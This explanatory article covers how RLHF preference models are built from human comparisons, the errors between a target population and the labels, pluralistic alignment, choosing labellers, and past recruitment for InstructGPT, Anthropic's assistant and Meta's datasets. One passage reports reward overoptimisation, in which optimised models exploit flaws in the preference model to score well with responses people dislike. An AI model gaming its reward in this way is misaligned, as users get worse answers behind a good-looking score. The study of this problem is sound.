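# Whose values a preference model represents: choosing the people who judge AI behaviour and adapting a model to those who were not asked

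## How human judgements become a preference model

A preference model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. Developers fit it to comparisons that people have made, then use its scores to steer a language model, the kind of AI system that writes a chatbot's answers. Many sources call the preference model a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the method as central to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made it standard practice.

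Few people make the comparisons. PRISM, a research dataset built to study how preferences vary between users and cultures, draws on 1,500 participants from 75 countries. An assistant trained on such data responds to everyone who uses it. Whether its behaviour reflects anyone beyond those participants depends partly on how they were recruited and partly on how the preference model is fitted to their answers.

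### From a comparison to a score

A preference model is trained on labels. To produce one, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it and records which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Most people can pick the better of two poems long before they could write it. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, presents this as the starting point for the method. Anthropic gave the labellers for early versions of its assistant Claude an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice, while other interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle. Most developers then keep only which response the labeller chose, so training treats "much better" and "slightly better" the same.

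Labellers also work from pages of written instructions, which laboratories seldom publish. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and much of the data in the first batches is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

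P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, because the result depends only on the gap, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

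To fit a preference model, developers take a language model already trained to predict text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. In the example, a label for A fits well (its probability is 0.73, with a logarithm of −0.31). A label for B fits badly (0.27, with a logarithm of −1.31), and training on it moves the two scores closer together.

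The formula has no term for the person who is judging. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1, whether 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver and each would choose A roughly three times in four. You cannot tell from the fitted scores which is the case. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe leaving out the judge as equivalent to assuming one user who holds the average preference. They add that even this average is right only if the labellers resemble the people the model is for. The missing information is only an anonymous number on each label to show which labeller gave it.

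Some researchers add a term for the labeller, though it often captures little about them. Liu and colleagues describe versions that multiply the score gap by a reliability factor β. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, a labeller with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, so both still favour A. With positive factors, the model can represent people as more or less accurate judges of one shared ranking, but it cannot represent two careful people who rank the responses in opposite orders.

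### From a score to behaviour

Developers can use a preference model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model responds to many prompts, the preference model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the language model from drifting too far from the starting model, developers subtract a penalty from the score. They maximise the average of r − τ·KL, where r is the score, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old, and τ sets how heavily the drift counts. The second way, best-of-N sampling, needs no further training. The language model writes, say, 16 responses to the same prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

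Both routes search for responses the preference model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues report that optimised models can become repetitive or long-winded, producing responses that score well but that people dislike; drawing more candidates in best-of-N can worsen the problem, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that scores well because of a flaw in the preference model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate preference model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so in its standard form it also has no term for the person judging.

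Human labels are now one of several training signals. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the responses. In the best-known example, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses using a list of written principles, and an AI judge then picks between pairs of responses to produce labels. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers often reward correctness directly instead of using preferences. Lambert describes a case in between, where the request is for a description of the ocean in lowercase. A model generates one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and the first can be labelled as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

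People are still involved in the process. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and gather data, Anthropic stated for Claude 3 that data workers select preferred outputs for training, and made a similar statement for Claude 4. Liu and colleagues find that many systems that rely on AI feedback keep some human supervision as an anchor, and they consider human feedback still necessary for tone, safety and other matters that no program can check. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the feedback is human and how much is AI because, as Lambert observes, they can't trace a model's behaviour back through its data to the instructions that labellers received. Using an AI judge still leaves the question of whose preferences count, because people wrote its principles and their judgements shaped it.

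### From a population to a model

Four steps separate the people a developer has in mind from the finished model, and each can introduce its own error. Survey researchers have names for most of these errors. For example, a developer might want a preference model for the adults of one country, who are its target population. The developer hires a labelling company, whose registered workers form the recruitment pool. Some of those workers take the job and become the panel. The panel produces labels, and the developer trains the model on them.

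Coverage error enters at the first link. Adults who have never registered with the labelling company cannot be asked, even if the budget for labels grows. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in data from online platforms, stresses that this error exists before anyone draws a sample. The paper on the weighting software *balance* (2023) retells the standard example, in which a magazine polled people from a list unlike the electorate and predicted the wrong winner.

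Two kinds of error can arise when developers draw a panel from the pool. Sampling error arises because they ask only some of the pool. Its random part, which a poll's margin of error measures, shrinks as the panel grows. Non-response error arises because some of the people invited decline. If those people would have judged differently, a larger panel with the same pattern of refusals will have the same bias but less random error. Developers can weight the panel afterwards to bring it closer to the population, but the weighting can introduce its own mistakes, which *TED-On* lists as adjustment error.

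A panel's labels contain measurement error because a label may not record what the person prefers. Some of this error is routine: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists longer answers that look more helpful, fluent wrong answers that are chosen over halting right ones, and standards that drift over the course of a job. Some also comes from the instructions, since much preference data is produced by people applying somebody else's criteria. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that labellers for the Community Alignment dataset followed their own opinions instead.

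Labellers may also have had no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They tested labellers' consistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the flips may have happened because removing people changed who was on the panel, not because it removed noise. Still, verdicts that change this often when some labellers are removed are a shaky basis for claims about a public. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this problem does not affect the many comparisons where one response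 is plainly better. They also point out that no consistency check would catch a difference in interpretation, such as one labeller always taking "helpful" to mean informative and another always taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

The last step, from labels to model, relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which treats everyone as one judge. Disagreement between people is therefore lost, even if the panel and its labels are perfect. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the scores and leave the language model poorly matched to its target population. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it moves the language model towards kinds of response that nobody on the panel saw.

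### Three things "represents" can mean

Even if every link held, it would still be unclear what a representative model should do when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three answers, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, have since built a fuller taxonomy on them. Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. People might want to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep access as it is.

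A response covers the range of views if it sets out all three positions. This is called Overton pluralism, after the political term for the span of ideas the public finds acceptable. Two fractions measure it: the share of the positions people hold that the response includes, and the share of the positions in the response that people actually hold. A response that gives the first two positions and an invented third, a ban on all vehicles, scores two-thirds on both. Without the second fraction, a model could look more inclusive by making up opinions.

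Adapting faithfully, or steerable pluralism, means that the model follows a stated perspective. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should give the answer that this priority supports. The adaptation is faithful if the answer moves closer to what people with that perspective say when asked. A change alone is weak evidence, since a crude stereotype would also change the answer.

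Matching the distribution, or distributional pluralism, means that the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour no change, the model's answers over many draws should split in the same proportions. Sorensen and colleagues note a drawback, that harmful opinions also appear in proportion to their popularity.

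A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The standard preference model is especially poorly suited to the second, because it has no input through which a developer could specify which group or person to adapt to. Wu and Bodhwani also insist on choosing separately whose preferences define success: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They leave out the individual user because predicting one person well shows nothing about whether a system represents disagreement in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. That classification is more convenient for methods that learn from a person's own labels, since the technique is often much the same for a person and a group, but Wu and Bodhwani's warning about what success with one person shows still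 applies.

### A score for how closely views match

To check a claim about the distribution of views, researchers need to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. The commonly used similarity score comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared language models with American opinion polls. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work of moving each share of answers is the size of the share times the number of steps it moves.

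Take a question with four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". One group answers in the proportions [0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1] and another in the reverse, [0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4]. To turn the first into the second, move 0.3 of the answers from the first option to the last, three steps away, which costs 0.9, and move 0.1 from the second option to the third, which costs 0.1. The distance is 1.0. The largest possible distance on four options is 3, when everyone in one group sits at one end and everyone in the other group at the opposite end. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. Over many questions, the score is the average:

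similarity = average over questions of [1 − distance/(N − 1)], where N is the number of options.

The measure suits ordered answers because it counts the steps between them. If every person answers "a great deal" and a model's answer is "a fair amount", one step away, the score is 0.67; if the model's answer is "not at all", the score is 0. Measures that ignore order would rate the two misses as equally bad. The score is still used, for example in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), and Elle (2025) applied it to preference models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle has the preference model score every answer to a survey question. She raises e to the power of each of these scores and divides each result by the total, which gives shares that sum to 1. With only two options, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. For options with no natural order, Elle uses a different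 distance but keeps the same scale from 0 to 1.

Scores can be high even when opinions differ greatly. In the example above, two groups with mirror-image opinions score 0.67, and a model with no information about either group that spread its answers evenly over the four options would score 0.83 against each. A model can also score high while leaving out an answer that people give. Wu and Bodhwani describe a case where people's answers divide 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model's divide 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the options are ordered, the score is 0.95, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten gives.

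Pooling people can also hide a model's errors about each group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical cases, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. For the population as a whole, the actual and predicted shares are both 50%, so the similarity score is a perfect 1.0, although it is 0.4 within each group.

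## Whose judgement is being asked for

A similarity score compares a model with the answers of some group, which somebody has to choose. Developers face the same choice before they collect any labels. A panel can represent only a particular population, and the right one depends on why the developer is asking. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 American adults who match the census on age, sex, education and region. The panel may represent American adults well, but it does not represent the users of the developer's chatbot, many of whom live elsewhere, and it will include only a handful of doctors.

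### What labellers are there to do

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can have: extending the developer's judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority.

In the extension model, labellers judge cases that the developer has no time to look at. A good labeller predicts what the developer would choose, and the developer has no reason not to overrule one who guesses wrong. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose labellers using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with themselves. The target population here is the developer, so someone who objects that such a panel is unlike the public is objecting to the panel's purpose.

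In the evidence model, labellers tell the developer something it doesn't know. If this is a fact about the world, such as whether a statement is true, the developer should look for people with the relevant knowledge and can turn others away. If it is a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a joke offensive, the natural source is ordinary members, in proportion to their numbers. Coyne allows, though, that a few people who understand the community unusually well could provide it instead. He places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model because the researchers mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

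In the authority model, labellers have standing to decide. A labeller's judgement counts as evidence because of its content and how likely it is to be right, whereas authority depends on who the labellers are. A lone labeller has no authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to accept its decisions. He compares the group to a small legislature, whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are mistaken. He concedes that nobody elected the group, so its claim to authority depends heavily on how the developer selected it.

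These roles come apart when labellers disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers call a response harmful and 30 do not.

- If they are extending the developer's judgement, whichever side differs from the developer has made a mistake, and better training or different labellers should fix it.
- If they are giving evidence about a fact, the majority is worth following provided each labeller is right more often than not. Condorcet's jury theorem supplies the arithmetic. When each labeller is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so adding unqualified people makes the result worse.
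- If they are giving evidence about a community's views, the 70–30 split is the finding, and recording only "harmful" throws it away.
- If they hold authority, the count doesn't settle the matter without an argument about fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, and it is easier to defend when the people who lose one vote have a chance of winning the next.

The usual quality checks suit only some of these roles. Developers often test labellers against the developer's own prewritten answers, or measure how much labellers agree. Both checks make sense for extension, and measuring agreement is also informative when the question is factual. Where labellers speak for a community or decide on its behalf, Coyne advises against both checks, because either could remove people whose dissent the panel is meant to record.

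### What goes wrong when developers mix the roles

Developers seldom say which role they have in mind, and their methods often suggest more than one. Coyne calls the most general failure self-defeat, meaning that one part of the process works against another. A developer might recruit people in order to learn a community's standards, then drop those who disagree with the developer. He finds only minor cases in the 2022 projects. Anthropic, for example, kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' opinions into judgements that were supposed to be independent.

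Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. OpenAI told its labellers to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeller could judge this by company policy, another by their own conscience, and another by guessing what most people think. The preference model then pools answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labellers so often disagree, but he has no experimental evidence for it, and the unstable preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues measured would also lower agreement.

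Misattribution occurs when what a developer tells the public about its process doesn't match what it does. A company might announce that experts or the public shaped its model while still filtering and overruling their input. Coyne considers this particularly serious because it appears to shift blame for harm away from the company, which kept control.

Some combinations are possible. If a developer wants to follow a community's standard, extending the developer's judgement means finding people who know that community. Evidence and authority can also coexist, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because jurors tend to find the truth and because the court chose them at random. Extension and authority cannot coexist, because a developer that selects labellers for agreeing with it removes the independence their authority would depend on.

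### The candidate populations

RLHF does not itself favour any population. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that either experts on ethics or the affected public could decide what goes into it. In *Who is the public?*, Jessica Dai (2026) considers who could count as the public when researchers want public feedback on AI systems: users, study participants and poll respondents, or anyone who wants to report a problem. These groups are defined partly by how researchers reach them, so a researcher can easily end up treating whoever was reachable as the public.

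Users know the system, and much of its effect on the world comes through them. Dai has studied posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum for this reason. Records of use show what people did with a chatbot, but not why they did it or what came of it. Users may also differ from everyone else. At a workshop that Dai ran in August 2026, Emma Pierson presented polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. The polls measured attitudes to AI rather than judgements of responses, but the gap is a reason not to assume that users represent the public.

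The case for asking the general public rests mainly on legitimacy. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to put them into practice. He cites Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 alongside new methods of consultation, though much else changed there in those six years. But when a product is sold worldwide, it isn't obvious who the public is. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), asked whether a vote on principles for AI should represent individuals or states. People from India and China would have more than a third of the votes if individuals counted equally, while Iceland would have as many votes as India if states did.

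A chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as job applicants when a recruiter uses it to rank applications. Their claim to be consulted rests on the intuition, stated in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017), that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Affected people can also supply evidence about harms that outsiders often fail to foresee. Coyne infers that a panel looking for harms needs a wide range of people more than it needs exact proportions. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) gives the best reply, which is that having interests at stake usually entitles people to fair consideration and only sometimes to a vote. For example, job candidates should be judged on their merits, but that doesn't entitle them to sit on the hiring committee.

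Affected people are hard to sample because there is rarely a list of them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose building evaluations from reports that individuals submit. These reports could reveal harms that no survey asked about. But people choose whether to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many people have the same problem.

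Domain experts have the strongest claim to be the judges where an answer is correct or incorrect regardless of opinion. Their claim weakens as the question turns to values. For example, a cardiologist knows the risks of an operation better than the patient does, but not how much risk the patient should accept. Somebody must also decide who counts as an expert, and on a disputed subject that choice can determine the answer.

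When a developer wants to know a particular community's own standards, such as whether a tone is respectful or a word is a slur, that community is the natural choice. A larger population would outvote its members on those questions. However, treating a group as a unit can misrepresent the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a country divided by language, where only some citizens still think the division is important. Reserving seats for each language group favours those citizens.

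### Letting the public decide who belongs to it

A developer that leaves this choice to the public must still decide whom to ask. It might let its users decide whether non-users count, or let adults in its own country decide whether foreigners do. A second panel could choose the members of the first, but someone would then have to choose the second panel. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Miller describes the regress as potentially infinite and concludes that a democracy with boundaries apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down".

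One solution is a rule that identifies the members without a vote. The best-known such rule is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Arrhenius defends it in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* with an imaginary referendum on where the United States should hold a nuclear test. The fallout would harm only Americans if the test were held over Nevada, and only Mexicans if it were held near the Mexican border. American voters choose the border. The vote follows the rules of the existing state but excludes everyone the fallout will harm.

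It is hard to say whom a decision affects. Suppose a panel is deciding whether a chatbot should stop answering questions about immigration law. Migrants lose a source of help if it votes to stop, but perhaps nobody is affected if it votes to change nothing. If only actual changes count, who should be on the panel depends on how it votes, which depends on who is on it. If possible changes count too, almost everyone in the world qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this dilemma as a reason to doubt that the principle solves the boundary problem. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, is willing to accept an unlimited range of voters, at least in an ideal world. Arrhenius answers that the principle is an ideal for judging procedures and need not work as a procedure itself. On that reading, a developer could still use it to see which of two possible panels leaves out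 more of the people its decisions affect.

The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a decision binds, as laws bind citizens. Miller thinks it suits governments better, because a vote gives people some protection against a power that can coerce them. It is less useful for a chatbot, which ordinarily coerces nobody.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, rejects the search for a general rule. Donors choose which charity gets their money, and lecturers set the exams for their own courses, because these arrangements serve the purposes of giving and teaching. The same reasoning supports choosing a panel by its role, as Coyne does. Some circularity remains, since someone still has to say what the panel is for. In practice that is the developer, which usually also keeps the final say over the model. The developer therefore has to give reasons for its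 choice of target population, because the panel's approval would presuppose that choice.

### Medication doses and abortion

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller a child of a certain weight can safely take. The correct answer does not depend on anyone's preferences, and Coyne treats medication dosage as a clear example of a question to settle with evidence, so the developer should ask pharmacists and doctors. A census-matched panel would do worse, and if most of its members shared a mistaken belief about the dose, enlarging the panel would make a wrong majority more likely. When two pharmacists disagree, either one of them is wrong or the question omits something important, such as another medicine the child is taking. The developer should find out which, rather than train the model to give each answer half the time.

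Abortion raises several questions. Lawyers and doctors can answer the factual ones, such as what a state's law allows and how often a procedure leads to complications. Which terms each side finds insulting is a fact about communities, so the developer should ask their members. But reasonable people disagree about whether the model should argue for a position, set out the main positions or decline to discuss them, and no expert can settle that for them. Coyne's example of such a question is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He assigns this question to authority, even though the election had a winner, because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

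Developers, as well as the public, have a serious claim to decide. Coyne accepts that they may use their own judgement where no independent standard exists. A company has an interest in how its product talks to people, and it remains responsible for the decisions it makes. But he thinks it is more responsible to seek binding input from the community on political controversies. The disagreement is over whether it is worse for a private company to decide such matters or for nobody to be clearly answerable for the result.

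If the developer hands the question to a panel, it must do more than choose the members. Miller argues that any democratic body also needs a domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and a scope (the issues it may decide). A panel of Irish adults might have standing to decide how a model discusses abortion with users in Ireland, but it is hard to see why its decision should apply in Texas. Its scope could include whether the model argues for a position but exclude what the model says about complication rates. Membership is also open to dispute. Abortion most directly affects people who can become pregnant, so a supporter of the all-affected principle might give them extra seats, while Miller's argument would allow the panel to consult them without giving them extra seats.

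Experts cannot settle even the dosing question alone, because whether a chatbot should tell an anonymous user what dose would kill an adult is a policy question that a pharmacist's knowledge only partly covers. Coyne recommends separating such questions and giving each its own labellers, instructions and way of handling disagreement. This would cost more than current practice, and the developer would still have to combine the results. If pharmacists favour an exact figure and the public favours a refusal, someone must decide how much each group's labels count. A single preference model already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it.

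## How labellers have been recruited

Once a developer has chosen a target population, it has to find people willing to spend hours comparing responses. It can hire contractors, post tasks on a crowd platform, commission a sample from a survey company, or ask the people who already use its product. These routes reach different people, and the pay, language and entry tests also affect who takes part.

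### Hired contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies out of seven. OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement for the flags and rankings and a grade of six for the replies.

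The test also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI wanted a team alert to the preferences of different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked about knowledge instead. But someone who can recognise insults aimed at a group may not belong to it or share its preferences on other matters.

Information about the team's background comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents (about four people each), and Americans made up 17% (about three). Roughly three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a degree. Fewer than half the team replied, so these shares are only a rough guide to the rest of the team.

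The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the data. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, more than 96% of them in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The labellers had to guess what these customers wanted without seeing where a response would be used.

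It is hard to tell how much the screening changed the panel. For a later check, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. So the test doesn't seem to have made the team more uniform, although the two groups may not have judged the same material. Most comparisons in the training data had only one labeller, to save money, so the data don't show where a second would have disagreed.

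A few contractors can also supply much of the data, even when many are hired. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, used 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half the data. The tasks were difficult, so most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. For another OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), all the labellers were fluent in English and most were native speakers. Panels like these leave out people with little English, and usually people with less education. If the developer screens for agreement with its staff, they also leave out people who see things differently.

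### Crowd platforms

A crowd platform is more open, because anyone who qualifies can pick up a task. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic invited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried the site's general and international workers but thought the quality was considerably lower, based on spot checks and not a systematic study.

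Although entry was open, about 20 of the most prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. That is about 4% each on average, so if one of them preferred short answers, that preference would have affected about one label in 25. The researchers kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write well also judge well. This probably favoured confident writers of English, regardless of how well they judged the responses.

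Pay had a large effect on whose judgements dominated. Anthropic's regular group had about 30 labellers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. Upwork workers were paid by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which encouraged them to work quickly, and they also chose to do more work. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons, so the average Mechanical Turk worker's preferences counted four to six times as much as the average Upwork worker's, although nobody had decided that they should.

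Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen for agreement. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor, but they also found that workers who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores from their peers, because the responses were harder to tell apart. So a strict cut-off could have removed the people doing the most demanding work.

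The resulting pool was less diverse than the American population. Of the 28 regular workers in an anonymous survey, 19 were white, one was Black, one was Hispanic and none was over 54. Among 115 workers from the wider pool, 94 were white and only one was Hispanic.

Anthropic aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage, but academic studies often pay less. According to Dai, a typical study on Prolific, a platform many researchers use, offers up to $10 an hour. That is below the minimum wage in 30 American states but can be significant money elsewhere. People at her workshop were unsure how this difference affects who takes part. A single worldwide rate probably draws different kinds of people in different countries, which would make comparisons between countries harder to interpret.

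### Survey panels and quotas

Survey companies can fill quotas, which are target numbers for each group, so the mix of labellers depends less on who picks up a task. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. YouGov matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four responses to each.

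Quotas control how many people from each group take part, but not which people. A retired farmer who answers online surveys may differ from one who never does. Language also excludes people. The Indian participants could choose Hindi or English, so an adult who reads only Tamil or Bengali could not take part.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recruited participants from 75 countries but averaged only 20 per country, far too few to represent most of those countries. Only the American and British participants include subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which total 473 people. Participants wrote their own prompts, on topics where values tend to differ, and judged responses from 21 models. About 99% of the comparisons are in English.

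PRISM keeps each person's labels separate, which makes individual differences visible, but only one person judged each prompt. If one participant chose cautious responses and another chose blunt ones, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked about different topics, such as a bereavement and tax policy. It is hard to separate these explanations with a median of 19 comparisons per person.

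Because the YouGov participants all drew on the same 60 prompts, the Meta researchers could compare them more directly. They scored people on two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in decisions. People differed widely within every country, but the five national distributions looked much alike. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were not political. For everyday requests, a developer may gain more from recruiting varied people within a country than from adding countries.

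Some of the spread between individuals must be chance. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's score on either one is based on roughly seven choices, or fewer after the researchers excluded cases where the person chose an ordinary, uncurated response. With so few choices, even people with identical tastes would get somewhat different scores.

The Meta team then built Community Alignment, a preference dataset released in 2025. They hired its 3,603 labellers through a labelling platform, in the same five countries, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The labellers went through training and attention tests. Many also explained their choices in writing, and staff audited these explanations. The labellers judged four candidate responses at each turn of a conversation, using some prompts from the researchers and some of their own.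 The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, with a median of 67 per person.

Within this panel, 2,215 people form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers avoid calling these subsets representative because, unlike the YouGov samples, they do not match the population on education or region.

### When every candidate expresses the same values

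Even a well-chosen panel can reveal little about its members' values if the responses they judge are too similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would welcome words about faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If labellers are shown four responses and all are secular, the religious labellers can only pick the best of those, and their labels look much like everyone else's.

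A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Let v(A) be 1 if response A appeals to faith and 0 if it doesn't. Let q(A) stand for everything else that makes A good, and let w be how much a particular labeller wants an appeal to faith, with a negative value for someone who dislikes it. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × [v(A) − v(B)] + q(A) − q(B))

If A appeals to faith, B does not, and they are otherwise equally good, a labeller with w = 2 picks A 88% of the time and a labeller with w = −2 picks it 12% of the time. If both responses are secular, v(A) − v(B) is 0 and w has no effect, so both labellers pick A 73% of the time when it is better by 1 in other respects. Collecting more comparisons between secular responses would not reveal how the two labellers differ, and neither would recruiting a more varied panel to judge them.

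Language models usually produce sets of similar responses. The standard method is temperature sampling, in which the model writes several responses independently, choosing each word partly at random. The temperature sets how random the choice is. According to *Cultivating Pluralism*, sets of four responses made this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values. When the models answered in English, their values matched those of only 41% of the people surveyed.

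The researchers then tested whether this sameness gets in the way of training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates:

- responses that one Llama model, from Meta's own family of models, wrote by ordinary sampling;
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models;
- responses that one Llama model wrote together, after an instruction to make the four "represent diverse values".

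They call the last approach negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. For each set, another language model, GPT-4o, picked the response closer to a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers used these labels to steer two Llama models towards that value by four methods, from showing ten examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared the steered models' responses with those of the original models.

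With ordinary sampling, none of the four methods steered the models effectively. The retrained models beat the originals only about as often as chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Their win rates rose to around 70–90% when the candidates were deliberately varied.

The failure is more convincing because the labeller was GPT-4o, which applied one value throughout, so a narrow or divided panel cannot explain it. The success is less certain because GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, and on a hand-labelled test it was right 86% of the time for one dimension and 78% for the other. The experiment shows that varied candidates let a model learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values, but it does not show how well a model would learn what religious people want from their own labels.

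For Community Alignment, a model wrote three of the four opening candidates with the new method, and the fourth was an ordinary response. In the researchers' tests, 40% of the varied sets still had no traditional response and 47% had no survival-oriented one. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter, because an instruction to vary values may still leave all four responses equally long and equally formal. If labellers disagreed about length, their choices would then not show it.

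The same problem probably affected the 2022 datasets. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, but these mostly came from similar versions of one model. If OpenAI had replaced its 40 contractors with a national sample but kept the same responses, much of the sample's disagreement about values might still not have appeared in the data.

### A product's own users

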